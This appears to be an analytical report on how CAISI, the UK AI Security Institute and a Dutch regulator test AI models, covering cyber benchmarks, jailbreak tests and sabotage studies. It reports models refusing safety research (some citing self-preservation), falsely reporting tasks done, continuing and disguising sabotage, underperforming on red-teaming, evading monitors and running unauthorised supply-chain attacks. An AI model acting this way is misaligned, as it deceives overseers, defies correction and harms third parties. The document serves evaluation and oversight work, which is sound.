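CAISI also found that on politically sensitive questions, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). This behavioural finding is harder to interpret than the others because somebody had to decide which statements were misleading, and because the test looked for only one government's narratives. A model that repeated the US government's talking points would not have scored worse. The language of the questions also affects the results. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025,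 the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a test only in English would have found little agreement.

CAISI announced that DeepSeek's models were more expensive to use than comparable American ones, but it had compared one American model, GPT-5-mini, with one DeepSeek model, V3.1. GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average at a similar level of performance across 13 benchmarks.

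Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, went a good deal further. He said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested three models from one company, which cannot show much about foreign AI in general. Nor was the gap in ability so one-sided. CAISI published these scores, in percent, with the Kimi K2 Thinking results in December 2025:

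| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
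| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat V3.1 on all eight. But V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three and gpt-oss on six, and gpt-oss was the only American model tested that a buyer could download and run, as they could DeepSeek's. CAISI accurately stated that the best American model did better on almost every benchmark. "Trailing far behind" was fair for cyber tasks and security but exaggerated for most of the rest. CAISI's figures would probably meet the standard of accuracy and objectivity from the German wine case, but Lutnick's statement might not.

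### How CAISI computes "eight months behind"

The next report on a DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, carried no statement from Lutnick and was much more careful. Its main finding was that V4 Pro lagged about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI (2026) worked this out with a method borrowed from school testing, *item response theory*. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

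p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

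To convert the gap in scores into months, CAISI plotted scores against release dates and drew one trend line through the best American models and another through the best Chinese ones. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

The stated margin of error, 28 points either way, is small. The best American score rose by roughly 460 points in those eight months, or nearly 60 a month, so the margin is equivalent to about half a month of progress. The choice of tests matters far more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, so the lag on those tests was two months instead of eight.

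V4 and Opus 4.6 scored within five points of each other on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks. V4 was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three: a set of hacking puzzles, a set of abstract visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a program in another language. CAISI gave equal weight to each of five fields. The hacking puzzles were the only cyber benchmark run on V4, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one for abstract reasoning, so these three results made up about half of the total weight. CAISI ran only some of the hacking puzzles on V4 and estimated the full score from those.

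PortBench is a hidden test set that CAISI built itself, and most of ARC-AGI-2's questions are hidden too. DeepSeek could fairly object that nobody outside CAISI can check whether PortBench is a good test. CAISI had promised a description but not yet published one. CAISI's best defence is that it committed to the whole suite before seeing any results, unlike the testers of the Suzuki Samurai. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to show that it had set the model up correctly.

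DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to the public tests, as Toyota strengthened the side of the RAV4 that IIHS crashed, but hidden tests can also give lower scores because they are harder or call for different skills. To check for tuning, evaluators could write new questions in the style of a public benchmark and see whether V4's score dropped, much as IIHS crashed the passenger side.

CAISI reversed its earlier finding on cost. It compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was neither much worse nor much more expensive per unit of text. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison covered only tasks that both models solved, so it left out money spent on failures. Even so, CAISI's decision to publish the result suggests that it does not simply write what its Secretary wants to hear.

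### GLM-5.2 and comparing like with like

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, about level with an American model released six months earlier. In cyber tasks it matched one that was four months old. (UK AISI separately put the cyber lag at four to seven months.)

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, because GLM-5.2 scored about 42% on PortBench and the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%. But CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings, and it used Z.ai's own prompt on the mathematics tests, where scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. Stiftung Warentest would probably approve, because a maker has less reason to dispute a result when the tester has followed its instructions.

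GLM-5.2's security results were better than DeepSeek's had been. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on each model in a trial round, then used the most successful ones in the actual test. None of these hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system that invented new attacks eventually broke it, but took longer than it did with other open-weight models.

Refusals depended heavily on how CAISI asked. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests for help with a plainly malicious hack. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that stated no bad purpose but involved building a working *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.2 never refused, in up to 300 turns of conversation. A test using only the 30 requests would have made the model's safeguards look stronger than they were.

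These refusals are hard to compare with those of American models. CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' cloud services, and for the safeguards tests it left on the extra filters that the public gets. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filter that Z.ai may add to its own service. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the 2025 tests also used downloaded weights. The comparison is right for a company that plans to download GLM-5.2, since it will get the model without added filters. It may mislead somebody using Z.ai's own chatbot, and CAISI warned that results for the hosted versions might differ. CAISI also noted that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so a determined user could get the model to comply at least as often as it did in the tests.

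### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The British and American institutes jointly assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and published their findings on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two main tests.

One benchmark was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The most serious outcome is running the attacker's own code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

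The other was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful models did so in six and seven.

Ten attempts are not many. The table gives exact 95% intervals for each model's true success rate, treating the attempts as independent.

| Model | Completed | 95% interval |
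|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Unnamed model | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Unnamed model | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

Kimi K3's interval overlaps with both of the others, but the overlap is weak evidence that the models are equally good, because equality would require bad luck for one and good luck for the other at the same time. The reasoning that the National Bureau of Standards applied to its batteries is a better test. Kimi K3 and the model with six successes had seven successes between them in 20 attempts. If the two were equally good, the chance that Kimi K3 would have got at most one of the seven is about 2.9%, or 5.7% counting equally large gaps in either direction. Against the model with seven successes, the figures are 1.0% and 2.0%. This is decent evidence, but weaker than the institutes' phrase "significantly below" might suggest. It is weaker still because the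 two models were picked as the best of those tested, and the best scorers in a small test have usually had some luck.

Average progress shows differences that a count of completions misses, because the count treats an attempt that stops at step 31 the same as one that stops at step 3. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's ten attempts total 170 steps, including 32 from the one success, so its nine failures reached step 15 on average. If the 28.5 average covers the 20 attempts by the two unnamed models, their seven failures reached step 22 on average, further than Kimi K3's failures.

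The institutes did not publish the spread of these results, but we can calculate its upper limit. The averages would be least certain if every attempt had ended at either step 0 or step 32. Even then, the gap of 11.5 steps would be about twice its standard error, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. The real spread must have been smaller, because only one of Kimi K3's attempts reached the end. Together with the results of 0 and 20 out of 41 on ExploitBench, this gap leaves little doubt that Kimi K3 was behind.

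A single success is enough to show that the model can do this at all. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once given a way in. They added that the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failure might well prevent further attempts.

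### Who gets named

The Kimi K3 assessment names Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 throughout its text but refers to the models that beat them as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" or "the most cyber-capable models". A reader cannot tell how many models each average covers, or whether the same models did best on ExploitBench and completed the network attack.

The institutes gave no reason for withholding the names. They had switched off the American models' extra safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, and a company might reasonably not want its name next to scores from versions the public cannot get. However, CAISI had also switched off the safeguards for its GLM-5.2 assessment, published six days earlier, and that report named every model. Its ExploitBench scores were 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Opus 4.8. Perhaps the British institute preferred to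 withhold the names, or the later tests included models that were still confidential.

The names would also have helped readers check the figures. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in its own assessment, with a margin of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint one. A slightly different set-up could easily explain the difference. Readers can spot it only because both reports name the model, and they can't do the same for the American scores.

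CAISI published its assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September, and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic quoted this twelve days later in its own study. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got round the model's safeguards 64 to 100% of the time, but that they never worked on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. These findings may be right, but Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a neutral tester would be more convincing. CAISI is in a good position to be that tester, though less so while it publishes reports about only one side's products.

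This one-sidedness comes from CAISI's instructions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to study and publish evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI also tests American models, sometimes before release, under voluntary agreements with their developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that this work was continuing in July 2026, but the public sees very little of it. Under German law, a product tester may not select products one-sidedly. CAISI's selection is at least obvious, since a report on GLM-5.2 is clearly not a survey of the market. But a buyer can't use CAISI's published reports to find out which American model is easiest to hijack.

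### The order to stop publishing

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. He lasted four days, according to Transformer. The department thanked him and said that it had decided to go in another direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The Washington Post was blunter, reporting that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. When the same department tried to remove Allen Astin in 1953, it objected to his laboratory's results, whereas Burns left before he had time to produce any. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns.

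On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. It gave the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarised the reasons as officials' worry that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. The White House did not address the halt directly and told the Journal only that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

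The security argument has some force. A detailed report on what a model can do and which attacks get past its safeguards is useful to criminals as well as defenders. A tester may also find weaknesses before the developer can fix them. If the NSA supplies some of the tests, publishing the results could reveal what it knows.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued against the halt in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA should have a role but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and publish as much as possible. He said that published findings help other researchers build better tests. He also pointed out that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models, which a classified report could hardly have done.

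CAISI resumed publishing within three weeks. According to NIST, it finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July. Budd's letter may have helped, or the halt may never have been meant to cover Chinese models.

The published findings fit rather badly with the security argument against publishing. A high score for Mythos Preview is of little use to criminals unless they can get access to the model and past its filters. It is more useful to them to learn that GLM-5.2 is probably the best open-weight model for hacking, and that it will help build exploits if the user doesn't mention a malicious purpose, because anyone can download it. There is still good reason to publish this, since defenders need to know what they face. But the same reason applies to American models, whose customers also include companies and other governments.

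### The missing censorship results

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months in the job. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director, according to a Commerce Department spokesperson cited in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick about the turnover and the recent reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). His letter quotes the AI Action Plan, which told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". Khanna wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing such results and asked whether it would test for this in future.

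He was right about the reports. CAISI included political results for DeepSeek in September 2025 and for Kimi K2 Thinking that December, but not in its reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. However, the V4 Pro report came out on 1 May, a month before the executive order, so the halt in June cannot be why CAISI first left these results out. Under the plan, CAISI was also to publish these evaluations only "as appropriate", which gives the department a lot of discretion.

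CAISI may have dropped its only regular measurement of political behaviour because it had other priorities. Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million, roughly a sixth of what its British counterpart gets, and by 2026 it was more urgent to test whether a model could break into networks than how it answered questions about Taiwan. Dropping the measurement is still a loss, because CAISI's evaluations no longer show whether Chinese models have become more or less censored since 2025. CAISI also did not announce the change, whereas Stiftung Warentest has to put a new protocol to an expert board before it can drop a criterion from one test to the next.

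CAISI kept publishing after it became CAISSI in the autumn, but in early December 2026 the September assessment of GLM-5.3 was still the latest model assessment on NIST's list. The newer entries were guidance for others. One covered preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models. In another, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invited comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

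## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of named models

Britain's AI Security Institute publishes far more about American models than CAISI does. The models' developers usually cooperate, sometimes by sharing a model with the institute before release. The institute has used this access to study how models behave as well as what they can do.

### From colours to names

The institute published its first test results in May 2024. The month before, it had tested publicly available language models on hacking, chemistry and biology, acting independently, and safeguards. Even basic jailbreaks got past the safeguards, but the institute identified the models only by colour, so outsiders could not tell whose safeguards had failed. The institute's *Fourth progress report*, which announced the results, did not explain why it left out the names. Commercial secrecy is an unlikely reason, since anyone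 could already use these models.

The institute began naming models six months later, in November 2024, when it and its American counterpart published a test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In December they published one of OpenAI's o1. Oddly, both were pre-release tests, the kind developers have most reason to keep quiet about. In October 2024 the institute had said that it gave each company and each pre-release test a code name to keep information inside the testing team. That justifies secrecy only during a test, and the institute does not seem to have said publicly why it began naming models. It may have had little choice, because a report on a single new model is very hard to anonymise.

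The institute now names the models that a report is about, whether they come from Anthropic, OpenAI or a Chinese company. It is less open about names when it writes about the field as a whole. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, followed two years of studying more than 30 systems. The report shows how fast models are improving in areas such as cyber, chemistry and biology, but it does not rank products. The joint Kimi K3 assessment also left the leading American models unnamed. Ministers need to know about trends, but this information does little to help a buyer, as was true of the National Bureau of Standards' pamphlets.

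### Access by agreement

The institute tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It has partnerships with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and it added Microsoft in May 2026. It wants a version of each model without the usual training to be harmless, and it wants to be able to switch safeguards off and train the model further. It also asks for regular talks with the company's own testers and for their results. It would like a guarantee that the developer will not log the institute's tests, presumably because a company that kept the questions could train on them.

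The quickest round of testing takes one to two weeks, including the report, and the most thorough takes several weeks. A developer that hands over its model late therefore limits how thorough the testing can be.

Buying models anonymously, as Consumer Reports buys products, would provide almost none of this, because a shopper can't buy an unreleased model or one with its filters off. But a shopper gets the same version as everyone else, while the institute may test one that the public never uses. Euro NCAP bans prototype parts for this reason. The institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 gave some reassurance on this point. The testers used the released version for one measurement because the pre-release version was unavailable, and the two behaved very similarly on related measurements. The institute could check this routinely and cheaply by buying access to every model after release and repeating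 a few tests.

Developers see at least some findings early, because the institute aims to report back to them before release. In its 2024 account of its methods, the institute mentions no right for developers to edit or block a report, but it also does not set out the terms of the agreements. Results can also become public before the institute publishes its own account of them. Gooding wrote about one finding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* in early September 2026, more than three weeks before the institute published its report. Stiftung Warentest has written rules on what a manufacturer may see and when, and the institute would be easier to trust if it published its own.

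### Simulated research assistants

AI companies increasingly use their own models for research, including research on making later models safe. A model that secretly did this work badly could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* reported tests for such sabotage on Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. The full account, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.

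In these tests, the model works as a research assistant inside a fictional AI company. A second model, Sonnet 4.5, plays the user and makes up the result of every command. This second model runs on Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. To make the simulation convincing, the testers studied the network traffic of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and copied its tools.

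The scenarios vary in the purpose of the research, the task, whether the research would change the tested model or another one, and whether the model works alone or with a user. In one possible combination, a user asks Opus 4.5 to write training data that would make Opus 4.5 less inclined to preserve itself.

The testers found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few conversations, and people reviewed a sample of these and judged every one in it a false alarm. But the testers had no confirmed case of sabotage to tune the grader on, so it might well miss a bug planted to look like an honest mistake. The case study also doesn't give the total number of runs, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. With 30 runs, a model that sabotaged nearly 10% of tasks would have about a 5% chance of showing no sabotage. The institute's main caveat is that a model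 might sabotage research only when it was confident of getting away with it.

Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, while Opus 4.1 did so much less often and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Some refusals included the argument that a model's self-preservation could be valid and worth keeping. Others cited objections to a model helping to train itself, or to changes on that scale without human approval. When working alone, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often reported a task as finished without attempting it, though they sometimes complied after two or three automatic reminders.

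Sonnet 4.5 also refused real work at the institute. A researcher asked it to alter transcripts so that models would mistake a test for real use, and it agreed only after the researcher wrote a list of questions and answers justifying the project. Opus 4.5 still refused after reading the list.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researcher knows about it and can use another model. The test also partly caused some of the refusals. The testers had told the simulating model to "get the target model to sneakily sabotage the task", and the simulating model sometimes turned harmless tasks into dubious ones. For example, it changed a project on better mathematics into one on doing pupils' homework for them. The editor who wanted someone to roll the Suzuki Samurai was also seeking a bad result, but unlike him, the institute ran a comparison without the instruction. In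 that comparison, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.

### Telling a test from real use

Souly and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, or how well the models could recognise a test, in two ways. In one, software scanned the transcripts for any mention of a possible test, and people checked what it flagged. The table shows how often the models made such mentions, with and without *reasoning*, in which a model writes out its thinking before it acts.

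| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

A model that mentioned a test often went on to treat the situation as real. But not mentioning a test is not good evidence that a model was unaware of it. GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but the institute could not read its reasoning, where such a remark would be most likely. Rewinding also complicates the count, because the simulating model could abandon a conversation when the tested model became suspicious. The percentages therefore average over all versions of a conversation, including the abandoned ones.

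In the other method, the testers asked the model to identify tests. They either showed it two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was the test, or let a conversation finish and then asked whether it had been a test. The transcripts of real use came from the institute's staff using Claude Code.

Accounts of this work disagree about whether the models could tell the tests from real use. According to the institute's papers, it depended on the task. When the simulation ran ordinary tasks from real use, the models did little better than guessing. Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 62%, and most did worse than a coin toss. But in the sabotage scenarios, which are the ones that matter here, the models reliably identified the test when asked. How often they noticed without being asked is much less certain. The simulation itself was convincing, and the models recognised the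 test from the sensitive, high-stakes request.

More realistic test rollers might have fooled Volkswagen's software, but better simulation does not help when a model can recognise a test from the task itself. Souly and colleagues argue that this may not matter if real safety research makes the model equally suspicious, because it would then behave the same way in the test and in real research. The argument is fair, but the institute compared its scenarios only with its staff's ordinary coding. A better comparison would use real internal safety research, which Anthropic or OpenAI could supply.

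Test software can also reveal who is running the test. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off part of its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the research.

### Continuing another model's sabotage

By April 2026 the institute had expanded the tests to 297 scenarios. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, as well as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Again, none of the models sabotaged research of its own accord. If each scenario ran once, a model that sabotaged research 1% of the time would have had about a 5% chance of showing no sabotage in all 297. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 also almost never refused to help.

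The institute added a harder test, in which the model takes over a task from another model that has already begun to sabotage it. The new model can report the problem and correct it, or carry on.

| Model | Continued the sabotage | Disguised it when continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5–8% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | – |

The last column counts cases in which the model discussed sabotage in its private reasoning but presented its work as harmless. The institute measured this only where the earlier history already contained such reasoning. If the shares are the same in the other cases, Mythos Preview continued and disguised sabotage in about 4.6% of all cases, and the two older models did so in at most about 0.3%. This gap worries me more than the one between 7% and 3%, because a company can correct sabotage only if it discovers it.

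The situation is artificial, and the institute calls the evidence less direct than the main test's. But companies use several models on one project, so one model could inherit another's bad work. The institute did not know why Mythos Preview disguised its work so often. It also warned that all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked.

The clean record does not extend to other companies' models. In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research such as *red-teaming* (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

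### How circumstances change behaviour

Also in April 2026, the institute published a much larger study of what makes models misbehave. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) collected 628,653 samples from 23 named models in 11 simulated settings. Each setting gave the model a chance to do something people would disapprove of. For example, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress one recommending that the company stop using the assistant.

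The researchers varied 12 features of each setting independently. They called six strategic because a scheming agent should care about them. The strategic features included whether the model's goals conflicted with people's, whether the company planned to replace it, and whether anyone would check its actions. The other six included instructions on how independently to act, the date, and the amount of irrelevant text.

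They then fitted a formula in which the odds of misbehaviour are exp(*b* + *c*₁ + … + *c*₁₂), where *b* depends on the model and the setting, and each *c* depends on one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much better the formula fitted the data with the strategic features alone (*A*), with the others alone (*B*) and with all 12 (*C*). The strategic share is the average of what the strategic features explain by themselves, *A*/*C*, and what they add to the others, (*C* − *B*)/*C*. With invented values of 60, 50 and 100, these are 60% and 50%, so the share is 55%. The real share was slightly over half on average and between 30% and 70% for most models. More capable models were no more or less strategic by this measure, though they tended to react more strongly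 to conflicts between their goals and people's.

Telling a model plainly not to do things people would disapprove of had one of the largest effects on its behaviour. Whether misbehaviour would achieve anything had little effect, which is some evidence against calculated scheming, though the researchers caution that they had made this feature less obvious than the others.

The researchers' first versions of the settings typically produced no misbehaviour, so they changed them until some appeared. Consumers Union did something similar with the Samurai, but these researchers were more careful. They tested each change on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, to avoid tuning a setting against one model, and they registered their questions in advance. The rates of misbehaviour are still a poor guide to ordinary use, so the study reports how behaviour changes and does not rank the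 23 models.

Some of the misbehaviour was also mild. In one setting, a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, with time running out. The newest Claude models often asked for clarification instead of sending the email when their goals conflicted with people's, and the study counted this as unsanctioned behaviour. The earlier sabotage tests had counted refusals separately. Two reports on "misbehaviour" can therefore give different results for the same model and both be correct.

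### Attacks outside the task

Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) describes a cyber test that the institute ran in July 2026 with internet access on and misuse filters off. In 10 of 122 runs, models took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The actions began on 25 July, and the institute's monitoring flagged them on 28 July.

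The institute then built a fully simulated version of the problem and used it to test GPT-6 Astra before release. It asked the model only to complete a cyber test. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a complete *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did, in a smaller set of tests. GPT-6 Astra typically invented people to submit the code, and sometimes sent harmless contributions first to win trust.

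The attack rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, the model carried one out in 26 of 50 runs. When the testers stated more plainly that anything not listed was off limits, this fell to 4 of 49. A rate of 29.2% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the instructions, just as a tar reading is without knowing the size of the puff.

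The model often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as permission, even after noting that no human had written the reply. The institute warned that the model may have recognised the simulation and acted differently because of it. This is possible, but other models had tried the same thing on the real internet in the July incident, which makes the attacks harder to dismiss as a product of the simulation.

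### Zero Energy

The institute describes the conditions of its latest capability test well. In April 2026 it conceded that its simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones, and it then built harder ones in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke in on every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

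GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest in 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 74% to 100%. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no defenders, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Knowing these conditions lets readers judge the result fairly. The testing has covered only OpenAI's models so far, but the institute expects to test other companies' models later.

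### What developers changed

The clearest changes developers have made are to their safeguards. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards because of a jailbreak found by the British and American institutes. That December the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) credited the institute, only in general terms, with helping companies fix vulnerabilities before wide release.

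These accounts come from the companies and from the institute's own government, and outsiders cannot easily check them. A company can also fix a weakness without making its model generally harder to abuse. OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. This is sensible, but a model could pass and still be open to new jailbreaks, just as the RAV4 did well on the side that IIHS had tested. Anthropic's restructuring is more promising because it was meant to deal with a whole class of attacks.

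There is less evidence that behavioural findings have changed anything. The Claude models released after the November 2025 tests refused to help with safety research much less often, which the institute called an improvement. Anthropic knew about the problem and had good reason to fix it, since its own researchers need models that will help them. But the institute did not say what caused the change, and Anthropic may already have been working on the problem.

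## Chatbot tests by consumer organisations and a data protection authority

The AI Security Institute needs developers' help to test unreleased models or to switch off their filters. A consumer organisation can test publicly available chatbots without anyone's permission. Testing these chatbots is the better way to study advice on voting or tax, because people get such advice from the finished product, including any instructions, filters and search tools the company has added to the model.

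### Voting advice in the Netherlands

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), normally deals with privacy. But in October 2025, eight days before a general election, it published a study of the voting advice given by the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat (Euronews, 2025).

AP compared the chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two existing online voting aids that ask Dutch voters for their views on policy and show which parties agree with them. It gave the chatbots profiles of fictitious voters, each typical of one party, and asked which three parties fitted best. Euronews reports 200 profiles for each party in parliament, which would make at least 2,000 because AP mentioned at least ten parties, but Al Jazeera's *Don't ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives a total of 1,500. Either total is too large for the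 main result to be a fluke.

The chatbots put the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The far-right PVV came first in about 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The chatbots rarely put D66, VVD, SP or PvdD first. They hardly ever named BBB, CDA, SGP or DENK, even when a voter's positions matched the party's perfectly, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025).

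The 56% figure measures how concentrated the advice was, not how often it was wrong, but it implies a minimum error rate. If ten parties had equal numbers of profiles, PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profiles made up 20% of the total. Even if the chatbots put the right party first for all of those, at least 36% of all profiles had the wrong party in first place. With more than ten parties, the minimum would be higher. The right party may still have come second or third, which would matter to a voter who read the whole answer.

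For one chatbot, the two parties came first in over 80% of cases. The announcement does not name the chatbot. Naming it would have given voters the most useful information about an individual product.

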